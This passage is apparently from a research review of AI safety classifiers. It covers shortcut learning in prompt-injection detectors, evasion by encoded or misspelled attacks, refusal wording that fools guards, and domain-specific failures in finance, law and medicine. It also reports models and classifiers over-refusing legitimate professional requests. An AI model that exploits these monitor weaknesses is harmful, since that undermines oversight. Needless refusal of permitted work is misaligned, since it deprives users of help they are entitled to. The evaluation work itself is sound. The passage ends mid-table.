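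Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if r is 0.5 or less. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. Llama's rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so anyone who checked only frequency would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack.

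However, a feature can have low retention without being spurious. Mosscap supplies nearly all of the password-extraction attempts in the collection, so a feature that correctly recognised attempts to steal a password could lose most of its coefficient when Mosscap was left out. The measure identifies features that depend on one dataset, but someone still has to judge whether they are misleading.

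The features contain enough information to identify which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier that Fomin trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

If recognising the source is the problem, an obvious remedy is to stop the classifier from using that information. Fomin tried seven standard methods for doing this, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table shows the change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

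| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train a representation from which a second classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to dataset size | −1.0 |
| Do the same with the square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
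| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions is the most informative of these. It made the overall result worse, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Results on some individual datasets changed sharply, rising 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, and falling 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that identify an attack, which is unsurprising when 11 of the 17 datasets have only one label.

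Fomin also deleted the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, and its AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin explains that other features carry much the same information, so the paper does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. The gap is well established, but its cause is less certain. Shortcuts spread over many features could explain it, as could differences in what the datasets contain and how they define an attack.

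More training data may help where these remedies did not. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether an AI agent has encountered a prompt injection. As the training set grew, the probe did better on a strict held-out test, and the gap between its training and test results narrowed.

Leave-one-dataset-out results also depend on which datasets are in the collection. When Fomin left out only AdvBench or only HarmBench, the probe still trained on the other and caught 71.1% of the harmful requests overall. With both left out, it caught 44.6%. A collection with many similar datasets will therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is. The procedure uses fixed prompts, so it does not measure resistance to an attacker who studies the classifier and adapts.

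### Do large fine-tuned guard models show the same pattern?

A probe leaves the underlying language model unchanged, but most released guard models are made by fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Fine-tuning might produce a better concept of harm. Testing this with Fomin's method would take a lot of compute, because a model with billions of parameters would have to be fine-tuned once for every dataset, so the evidence is less direct.

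The closest comparison is the LR-Guard experiment, where, on every test set, the version trained on the matching dataset scored highest. Young's results with released guard models fit this pattern but have other possible explanations.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that fine-tuned guards can learn from their training data to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is safe. In two widely used datasets, responses to harmful prompts that contain a refusal are almost always labelled "harmless". The label is usually correct, but a response can include refusal wording and still be harmful. Guards trained on these datasets often missed such responses, and smaller guards in a family generally did worse than larger ones. Two guards whose training data had more varied examples of safe responses made the error much less often.

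Feng and colleagues then used examples of the error to select a small share of the internal components in seven guards, and switched those components off. This reduced the errors by about 79% on one benchmark and hardly changed overall accuracy. This is better evidence of cause than Fomin's, because removing the shortcut removed most of the errors. It concerns only one shortcut, though, and doesn't show how much of a guard's drop in performance on a new benchmark comes from shortcuts in general.

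Other studies suggest that guards react to wording more than to meaning. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that guard models often relied on keywords associated with the labels in their training data, and lost accuracy when the keywords changed. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) revealed prompts to several guards a tenth at a time. The guards often jumped from a low score to near-certainty that the prompt was unsafe when a single suggestive fragment appeared.

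*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) separates wording from meaning more directly in an experiment on Qwen3Guard. It measured how the guard's activations differ between mildly and bluntly worded requests, then added that difference to the activations for mildly worded harmful requests. The share of these requests that the guard flagged rose from 26% to as much as 91%, although their text had not changed. Adding a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The paper describes this result as consistent with a guard that reacts to wording, but not as proof, because it covers one guard and one intervention.

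Removing a known shortcut from the training data does not guarantee that a fine-tuned classifier will generalise. One such shortcut is an instruction's position in the prompt. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection rejected up to 90% of harmless tasks at the end of a prompt, compared with less than 10% before fine-tuning. To avoid this, Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a dataset of 5,441 prompts in which harmful and harmless instructions appear in the same positions and both include alarming words.

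Akhi fine-tuned all the layers of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on this dataset. Its accuracy was 100% on a random split, where 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set with three types of attack that were missing from the training data. Labelling everything in that set as malicious would have scored 66%. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every planted instruction of the types it had trained on, even when the documents and wording were new, but it caught only 18% of attacks disguised by encoding or altered spelling.

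This failure is due more to attack types missing from the training data than to the classifier learning a shortcut. Adding 24 examples of two of the missing types raised accuracy on a test of those types from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model helped nearly as much.

However, developers of general detectors can't know every type of attack in advance. ProtectAI v2, a released detector built on the same language model with different training data, was 93.6% accurate on Akhi's test and caught all 300 disguised attacks. But it caught fewer than half of the injections in deepset's public dataset, and only 8% of the instructions planted in emails and other material in Fomin's tests.

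## How do general safety classifiers perform in finance, law and medicine?

Three small open classifiers caught about 95% or more of the dangerous medical questions in one benchmark, while four general classifiers caught between 7% and 22% of the prohibited questions put to financial research tools. One explanation is that general classifiers recognise ordinary harm, such as poisoning, even in clinical language, but miss conduct that is wrong only under a profession's rules, such as unsuitable investment advice. The evidence supports much of this explanation, but there is also evidence of a third kind of harm, which is hard to recognise without expert knowledge.

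### Finance: the Bloomberg study

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (April 2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg tested four classifiers from 2023 and 2024: the original Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma 9B. They first wrote a risk taxonomy for firms that invest money, firms that arrange trades, and vendors that supply both with technology.

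Some of its 14 categories would suit any business, such as offensive language and personal data. "Social media headline risk" covers violence, weapons, drugs, self-harm and other material that could embarrass a firm. Others come from financial rules. "Financial services impartiality" covers advice on what to buy or sell, price forecasts and broker recommendations. "Financial services misconduct" covers inside information, market manipulation and bribery.

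The right label can depend on who runs the system. For example, a recommendation to start with low-cost index funds is a violation under the taxonomy. Many investment managers give such advice as their core business, so the risk for them is low. A technology vendor whose chatbot gives the same advice may unintentionally become a provider of financial advice.

The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. The events produced 10,400 inputs, of which 5,898 were unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, of which 772 were unsafe. At least three trained annotators labelled most items by majority vote. Subject experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no classifier should flag.

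Gehrmann and colleagues ran each classifier twice. The default run used the classifier's own taxonomy. For the expanded run, they added descriptions of the missing financial categories, and some others, to the prompt.

| Classifier | Recall on inputs, default → expanded | Recall on outputs, default → expanded | False positive rate on business queries, default → expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
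| Llama Guard 3 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 0.17 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.5% → 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.10 → 0.35 | 0.02 → 0.25 | 0.0% → 32.8% |

The added categories made a large difference only to ShieldGemma. With them, it still missed 65% of the unsafe inputs, and it flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary queries, so many that a firm could hardly use it.

ShieldGemma's precision and recall imply that the expanded version flagged about 12% of the safe inputs from the red-teaming events, compared with 33% of ordinary business queries, even though the red-team inputs include tricky examples. This is probably because the business queries are all about finance and the new categories describe financial topics. Testing only on the safe red-team inputs would have understated how often the classifier interrupts normal work.

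The overall recall figures make the classifiers look somewhat worse than they are. Nearly a third of the category labels on unsafe inputs are for prompt injection, irrelevance or discrimination, which the expanded prompts did not directly cover. For example, a question about the user's love life counts as unsafe in this taxonomy because it is irrelevant to finance, and no general classifier would flag it.

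Gehrmann and colleagues therefore also looked at headline risk, the category closest to what the developers designed the classifiers to detect. The first column below gives the F1 scores that the developers reported on their own test sets.

| Classifier | F1 on its developers' test | F1 on headline risk | Recall on headline risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
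| AEGIS | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The two F1 columns measure different things. The headline-risk score requires the classifier to identify the right category, and that category makes up a small share of the inputs, which lowers precision. Recall in the last column, which counts a flag for any reason, avoids both problems but is still below 50% for all three.

Gehrmann and colleagues argue that differences in definition do not explain most of this drop, but their examples leave room for doubt. Every configuration let through "but Indian Govt is corrupt right?", and both versions of Llama Guard let through a question about where to buy a gun for self-defence. A financial firm may not want its research tool to answer either question, but a general assistant could reasonably answer both. Gehrmann and colleagues also found that all the classifiers usually caught inputs close to their own taxonomies,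 such as questions about violent crime.

### Newer classifiers on Chinese financial rules

Newer classifiers do better on general benchmarks, but most still do badly on financial rules. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built a test set from 3,120 documents published by Chinese financial regulators. A language model extracted prohibited behaviours from the documents and grouped them into 35 types of violation, which three financial experts reviewed. The same model then wrote the questions, and a range of models answered them. Three experts labelled the question-answer pairs and kept 1,020 after discussing their disagreements.

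Dou and colleagues disguised many of the questions to make them harder. In one, a user asks about changing merchant codes and adding partners to a whitelist so that an automated system produces fewer false alarms. The user says this is not an attempt to avoid compliance, but the changes would weaken an approved control.

The table compares F1 on this test set with the average F1 on general safety benchmarks. PolyGuard-Qwen is a multilingual moderation tool.

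| Classifier | Prompts, general | Prompts, finance | Responses, general | Responses, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.6 | 23.9 | 71.7 | 28.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 71.7 | 17.0 | 79.1 | 29.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 86.1 | 52.5 | 72.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 86.8 | 35.5 | 85.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 85.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 19.4 |

The low scores on financial prompts mean low recall. About 73% of the prompts are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 84. If both classifiers were at least as precise as random flagging, Llama Guard 3 caught about 14% of the unsafe prompts and strict Qwen3Guard about 22% to 23%.

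Qwen3Guard's F1 of 73.5 on responses is an exception. It falls to 19.4 when "controversial" counts as safe, so the classifier evidently labelled many of the answers "controversial" rather than "unsafe". An answer that explains how to get round a control is probably easier to recognise as unsafe than a carefully worded question about the same control.

OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.1 scored 74.3 on the prompts and 64.1 on the responses. Dou and colleagues gave the general-purpose models the financial taxonomy, while the safety classifiers used their own instructions, so some of GPT-5.1's lead on prompts may come from seeing the taxonomy. The test is also entirely in Chinese, which could explain part of Llama Guard's drop but is unlikely to explain Qwen3Guard's, since Qwen3Guard comes from a Chinese company.

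### Law and other regulated fields

The broadest comparison across regulated fields is *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 classifiers in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. Its dataset, which has appeared under the names PolyGuard, Poly-Guard and GuardSet-X, is unrelated to the multilingual tool in the table above.

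They built the dataset from real policy documents in four steps:

1. A software agent searched websites for policies and extracted the text. Legal sources included the American Bar Association, several state bars and the UK judiciary. Financial sources included the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers.
2. GPT-4o turned more than 150 documents into over 1,000 specific rules, grouped into more than 400 risk categories.
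3. Language models with weak or no safety training wrote examples that break a given rule.
4. A model rewrote each unsafe example as a safe one on the same topic, so that the topic alone would not reveal the label.

The full dataset has over 100,000 items, including conversations and deliberate attacks. The table shows F1 for a selection of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Finance | Law | Education | Cybersecurity |
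|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 85.9 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 83.9 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 77.9 | 89.1 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 64.1 | 46.0 | 56.7 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 81.6 |
| OpenAI moderation (omni) | 16.6 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 59.1 |
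| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.9 | 2.8 | 18.2 | 51.3 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The average F1 across the 19 classifiers is 63 in cybersecurity, 46 in finance and 38 in law. Fourteen of the 19 do worse in law than in finance. The choice of classifier affects F1 far more than the field does, with scores in finance ranging from 0 to 90.

Kang and colleagues also found large differences between risk categories within a domain for many of the classifiers, so a classifier with a respectable overall score for law can still miss most violations of particular rules. Newer versions of Llama Guard cover more types of risk but are sometimes worse at detecting common ones. In the general regulation domain, for example, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 5.3 on examples drawn from the EU's AI Act, compared with 47.8 for Llama Guard 2.

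Llama Guard's F1 scores in law overstate its performance. Llama Guard 4's F1 and its recall of 66% imply a precision of about 50%. Random flagging would do equally well if about half the items are unsafe, as the paired design suggests. WildGuard's precision in law works out at about 95%.

A likely reason for Llama Guard's false alarms is its category for specialised advice. The dataset labels a lawful question about how to file a document as safe, but an answer could count as prohibited legal advice under Meta's taxonomy. The safe rewrites remove the wrongdoing but keep the request for advice, so the classifier may be following its own policy correctly.

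WildGuard and Granite Guardian do well, but their scores do not show that they can enforce professional rules in general. The legal domain includes forged documents, fabricated evidence and fraudulent filings, and the financial domain includes fraud and money laundering. Anyone could recognise much of this as wrongdoing without knowing the profession's rules.

### Medicine: dangerous questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) introduced MedHarm, a benchmark of 1,100 harmful medical questions in ten equal categories, including covert poisoning, lethal overdose, drugging for sexual assault and chemical weapons. Language models drafted the questions, and reviewers with medical backgrounds selected and rewrote them. About 40% are disguised as professional requests, for example by claiming that the information is for a toxicology report. Li and colleagues added 1,000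 benign questions from a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam.

They then used four classifiers to screen the questions.

| Classifier | Harmful questions blocked | Benign questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI moderation (omni) | 46.0% | 0.2% |

Some of these figures disagree with others in the same paper. The counts are 1,044 of 1,100 (94.9%) for ShieldGemma and 1,063 (96.6%) for Granite Guardian. An appendix gives false positive rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's endpoint. Granite Guardian blocks fewer benign questions than ShieldGemma on the main figures, but it would block more than ShieldGemma's appendix figure. The large contrast between the three open classifiers and OpenAI's endpoint holds on either set of figures.

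High recall should be easy to achieve in this test because exam questions look quite unlike requests for help with a poisoning. The open classifiers' false positive rates are more worrying, because nothing in a licensing exam should look like a plan to harm somebody. A harder test would use legitimate questions about the same drugs and doses.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of having a classifier screen questions before a language model answers them. They used a model to score each answer for unsafe content and for "safe helpfulness", meaning useful medical guidance without the dangerous details. When Llama Guard screened questions for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell from 96.2 to 1.3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

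This drop occurred almost entirely because the system answered blocked questions with a standard refusal, which scores zero for helpfulness. Llama Guard let through 1.4% of the questions, and 1.4% of 96.2 is 1.3. The score covers only harmful questions, so it does not measure how helpful the assistant was to ordinary patients.

The classifier's refusals still deprive some users of useful help. Without it, Llama 3.1 usually refused the dangerous part of a question and offered something safe, such as advice to see a doctor. A person asking about a lethal dose may be in crisis, and a bare refusal offers no help. The classifier prevented unsafe answers to about 17 of the 1,100 questions and replaced more than a thousand mostly good responses. It would be easier to justify with OpenBioLLM 8B, a medical model that gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of the questions without screening and 0.1% with it.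 Developers could also preserve much of the help by sending flagged questions to a model instructed to reply safely.

OpenAI's endpoint blocked 46% of the harmful questions but added little protection to some models. The share of unsafe answers fell only from 20.7% to 18.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and did not fall at all for Llama 3.1. The endpoint mostly blocked questions that these models already handled safely. A classifier's recall on harmful questions can therefore overstate its value, which depends on how many questions it blocks that the model would otherwise answer unsafely.

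### Ordinary harm, expert knowledge and professional rules

The contrast between MedHarm and the financial tests fits the idea that general classifiers detect ordinary harm. MedHarm's categories are mostly murder, assault, suicide and drug abuse, which appear in almost every general taxonomy. The medical vocabulary makes little difference to the performance of the three open classifiers.

Comparing different benchmarks is weak evidence, however, because they differ in many other ways. The Bloomberg data allow a better comparison within one field. The table gives recall by category, counting a flag for any reason as a detection. All results use the default prompts except those in the last column, which use ShieldGemma's expanded prompt.

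| Unsafe inputs | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma | ShieldGemma, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and help with trades | 1% | 32% | 5% | 0% | 73% |
| Financial misconduct | 23% | 37% | 43% | 16% | 55% |
| Confidential information | 1% | 14% | 4% | 1% | 24% |

Misconduct such as bribery and market manipulation is close to ordinary crime, and under the default prompts every classifier caught more of it than of the requests for advice. The difference was small only for Llama Guard 3, whose taxonomy has a category for specialised advice. The other classifiers had no rule against questions such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the American stock market) and caught almost none of them.

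ShieldGemma's jump from 0% to 73% suggests that it could already recognise requests for advice but had no instruction to flag them. Its 33% false positive rate shows that the instruction it was then given was too broad. Recognising that a question concerns an investment is much easier than deciding whether answering it would break a rule. These results don't show whether a better written policy can solve this.

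Unsuitable financial advice can be difficult for general classifiers to detect. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) describes a language model, acting as a financial adviser, that recommended moving $500,000 into a high-yield savings account and selling certain assets. A savings account is an ordinary suggestion, and the text contains nothing a general classifier would flag as dangerous. The breach was making these recommendations without asking about the client's goals, income or tolerance for risk.

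In jurisdictions that reserve legal practice for lawyers, a chatbot may not advise a user on a case, even if the advice is correct. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found such advice in 52% of chatbot responses about immigration, the area of law with the lowest rate. The audit also reports that in January 2026 Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards in its constitution, the document that guides its models' behaviour. Claude Fable 5, a later model, gave significantly more legal advice than Claude Haiku 4.5. A classifier trained on the old constitution would flag answers that Anthropic now permits, while one trained on the new version could let through answers that break professional regulations.

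The simple explanation does not explain some failures. The Bloomberg classifiers missed most financial misconduct, even though much of it is plainly dishonest. Every configuration missed a question about how to keep a failure to comply with environmental and social standards out of a quarterly report. A reader doesn't need a profession-specific rule to see that hiding such a failure is deceptive, but does need to understand the jargon.

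In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on this kind of technical language. They collected 2,646 terms from finance, medicine and law, and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. One example is a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's counted value to allow for risk, so hiding one can mislead investors. The table gives the F1 scores of five general classifiers on prompts.

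| Classifier | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Aegis Defensive 7B | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| Llama Guard 7B | 66.3 | 41.2 | 65.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 |

Five of the seven general language-model classifiers in the comparison score lowest in medicine. WildGuard's F1 on responses is 82.4 in finance and 83.1 in law but 62.8 in medicine.

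The type of harm helps to explain the reversal. The word "obscure" signals deception even to a reader who doesn't know what a haircut is in finance. By contrast, one of the harmful medical prompts is a request for instructions on giving a nutrient enema with solutions intended for intravenous use. Nothing in it hints at bad intent, and a reader needs clinical knowledge to realise that the procedure could injure the patient.

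The medical result needs some caution because experts checked only the financial labels. Three language models labelled the medical and legal prompts, and at least two had to agree on the exact category. In finance, model and expert labels agreed very closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for prompts, and Choi and colleagues take this as support for the other labels. But the models may label prompts about unusual medical procedures less accurately than prompts about fraud, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors in medicine could be labelling errors.

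Llama Guard 3 8B's results in finance depend heavily on the harms in the test. Its F1 on financial prompts is 74 in Choi and colleagues' test, 36 in the Bloomberg study and 24 on the Chinese rules. Its overall financial score from Kang and colleagues is 50. The share of unsafe items does not explain this range, because the Chinese test has a higher share than the Bloomberg data and should produce a higher F1 for an equally good classifier. Language and disguise may explain some of it. Still, saying that Llama Guard 3 works or fails in finance means little without describing the violations tested.

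Developers of medical classifiers now make similar distinctions. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) separates medical safety, compliance and ethics, and assesses each response on all three. A wrong dose is a safety problem. A chatbot that exceeds its authorised role by prescribing drugs violates compliance, even if the dose is right. Revealing a patient's condition to someone who isn't authorised to know it is an ethical violation, even if the information is accurate.

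The report also describes an answer that recommended a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a patient with an LDL cholesterol level of 195 mg/dL. A statin could have been the right treatment, but the US guideline cited in the answer does not apply to levels above 190 mg/dL. To detect this error, a classifier has to know the guideline or look it up, rather than rely on a category for crime or a general rule against medical advice.

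### Legitimate questions that classifiers block

Professionals need to discuss dangerous subjects, such as poisons for a toxicologist, money laundering for a compliance officer and violence for a criminal lawyer. In Li and colleagues' examples, Llama Guard 3 1B blocked benign questions, including one about drugs for breathing distress in dying patients. It also blocked a question about what rates of sedation cause dangerous breathing problems in intensive care and how clinicians can prevent them.

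Language models themselves rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) measured explicit refusals on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Rates were higher in some languages, with GPT-4o refusing 2% of questions in Zulu and none in English. These questions differ from those in MedHarm, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a classifier that blocks between 3.8% and 7.4% of exam questions would probably cause far more refusals than a recent model does on its own.

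Models can be much less reliable in criminal law. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of 200 criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. A court or law firm might run such models on its own computers to keep case files confidential. In half the runs, the prompt began with a statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court.

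Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 19.0% to 40.3% with this introduction, although the introduction should have made the request look more legitimate. The effect was strongest in English (18.8% to 69.0%) and weak in German (25.6% to 28.5%). The Swiss model Apertus's refusal rate in French rose from 1.1% to 19.3%. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 refused no more than 0.3% of the paragraphs overall.

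These refusals came from the answering models, not from a separate safety classifier. They matter for classifiers because classifiers and answering models both learn from examples of harmful text, and court judgments describe violence and sexual offences in detail. The study does not establish why the professional introduction made refusals more common. An institution should test the whole system with the introduction and document types its staff use, because a classifier may pass a test on short questions and then block the case files.

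Telling a classifier to trust users who say they are professionals is not safe either, because many of MedHarm's harmful questions include a professional justification and text alone rarely proves who wrote it. A hospital can verify staff through their accounts and apply different rules to doctors and patients, but a public chatbot has no comparable evidence of who its users are.

How much over-blocking is acceptable depends on the use. A patient with a toothache can rephrase a blocked question with little inconvenience, but a doctor in an emergency may not have time. Precision also falls when harmful questions are rare, so the benchmark rates alone are not enough to decide whether a classifier is worth using.

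### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant about a 72-year-old patient with a new headache and blurred vision, and the assistant recommends a painkiller and an appointment in two weeks. Nothing in the reply looks dangerous, but it is harmful because it doesn't recommend urgent treatment. These symptoms can indicate giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if it isn't treated quickly.

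Omissions like this are common in AI medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 100 real cases in which doctors had sought advice from specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians listed about 42 possible actions per original case (4,249 in total), such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Specialists then rated how much each action's benefits outweighed its harms, or the reverse. The benchmark can therefore count both harmful recommendations and important omissions.

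The main comparison covers 20 language models and four medical tools that search reference sources before they answer. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Wu and colleagues did not test safety classifiers, but their result shows a limit of filters for dangerous content. A filter with perfect recall on MedHarm could still miss most of the severe errors that NOHARM measures, because it would be checking a legitimate question from a doctor and an answer made up of harmless sentences.

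The benchmark also includes a hypothetical system that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system in the main comparison, yet an empty reply would pass every filter for dangerous content. A hospital therefore cannot assume that blocking an uncertain question is safe, because the patient may need an action that the blocked answer would have recommended.

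MedGuard counts a response as unsafe if it is missing warnings or if there isn't enough information to establish that it is safe. To apply this definition, a classifier needs the patient's details and must work out what a good answer would contain, which can be as difficult as answering the doctor's question.

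## Can a written policy replace retraining?

Rewriting the policy can replace retraining if a careful reader could apply the new rule without special knowledge and the classifier uses the policy it receives. Many classifiers use it only partly. In one test, researchers deleted the rules that unsafe texts had broken, and a classifier built for custom policies changed its verdict to "safe" only 36% of the time.

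### How a policy-conditioned classifier works

A policy-conditioned classifier reads the written policy together with the content it has to judge. Some of these classifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict, and the verdict often includes the name or number of the broken rule. A developer can change a rule by editing the policy, and the new version applies from the next message. The same change to a fixed-taxonomy classifier requires new labelled examples and retraining.

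OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. Its two sizes, 120b and 20b, are fine-tuned from OpenAI's open general-purpose gpt-oss models. OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It says it trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, giving it a policy and some content and rewarding it for reaching the same judgement as human experts.

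OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports multi-policy accuracy. The classifier receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the verdict is right under all of them. Suppose a message insults a nurse and recommends a dose, which breaks the policies on harassment and medical advice but not the one on privacy. A classifier that misses only the medical advice violation gets no credit for the message.

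| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

An accuracy of 46.3% is probably better than it sounds. With five policies per item and independent errors, it would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the actual per-policy accuracy is unknown.

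Fine-tuning raised multi-policy accuracy by 13.8 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one, but raised F1 on the two public datasets by only 2.5 to 4.2 points. The training therefore seems to help most when several custom policies apply at once. Even in the multi-policy test, a model could reach the right verdict without relying on the policy, because many policies forbid things that a general-purpose model would classify as harmful anyway.

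OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be the better choice for "more complex risks". But it also recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for highly nuanced domains that smaller classifiers handle poorly. A hospital's risks are both complex and nuanced, so a hospital can't choose between the two on this advice alone. The choice probably depends on whether the developer has the labelled data to train a classifier. OpenAI recommends the written policy for developers who lack enough examples of each risk, or whose rules have to change quickly.

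### Why a new policy may change nothing

If developers train a classifier with the same policy in front of every message, the policy can't help it predict which messages are unsafe. The classifier can minimise its training loss by learning what unsafe messages look like and ignoring the policy. Its verdicts may then stay the same when a developer replaces the policy.

*SingGuard* describes this as a shortcut from surface patterns in the content to fixed labels. The shortcut may help explain why adding financial categories to the prompt did so little for most of the classifiers in the Bloomberg study.

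*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama Guard 4, a fixed-taxonomy classifier, with Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model from the same family, on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own taxonomy and 0.24 with the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. Llama 4 Scout reached 0.44 with the same policy.

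The policy did have some effect on Llama Guard, reducing the share it flagged of another 1,000 posts, all harmless and from verified organisations, from 15.3% to 4.5%. But safety training had apparently made the model worse at applying somebody else's rules. Part of Llama Guard's disadvantage may come from the unfamiliar format, since these are social media posts, often with images, rather than conversations with an assistant.

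### Training on altered rules

If the same text is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe in the training data, depending on the policy, a classifier can't learn the labels from the text alone. SingGuard's developers, a team at Ant Group, built such data as follows:

1. Take a labelled text and the rules that apply to it.
2. Alter the rules, for example by widening one, adding an exemption, removing some or writing a new one.
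3. Work out the correct label again under the altered rules.
4. Have other models check that the rule and label fit the text, and discard or revise examples that fail.

For example, a sentence giving the standard dose of ibuprofen is unsafe under a rule against medical advice, but becomes safe if the developer exempts information printed on the packet.

SingGuard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" before it writes out its reasoning, and after ordinary fine-tuning the reasoning tended to justify that first word. The reinforcement learning stage therefore rewarded the final answer and excluded the first word from the update, so that the reasoning could correct the first word.

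They tested the result on 2,000 examples, 500 for each of the four combinations of labels under the default taxonomy and the altered policy. The table gives accuracy. Qwen3-VL is a family of general-purpose models from Alibaba.

| Default label → label under the altered policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | SingGuard, no reasoning | SingGuard, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 56.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
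| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 95.2% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
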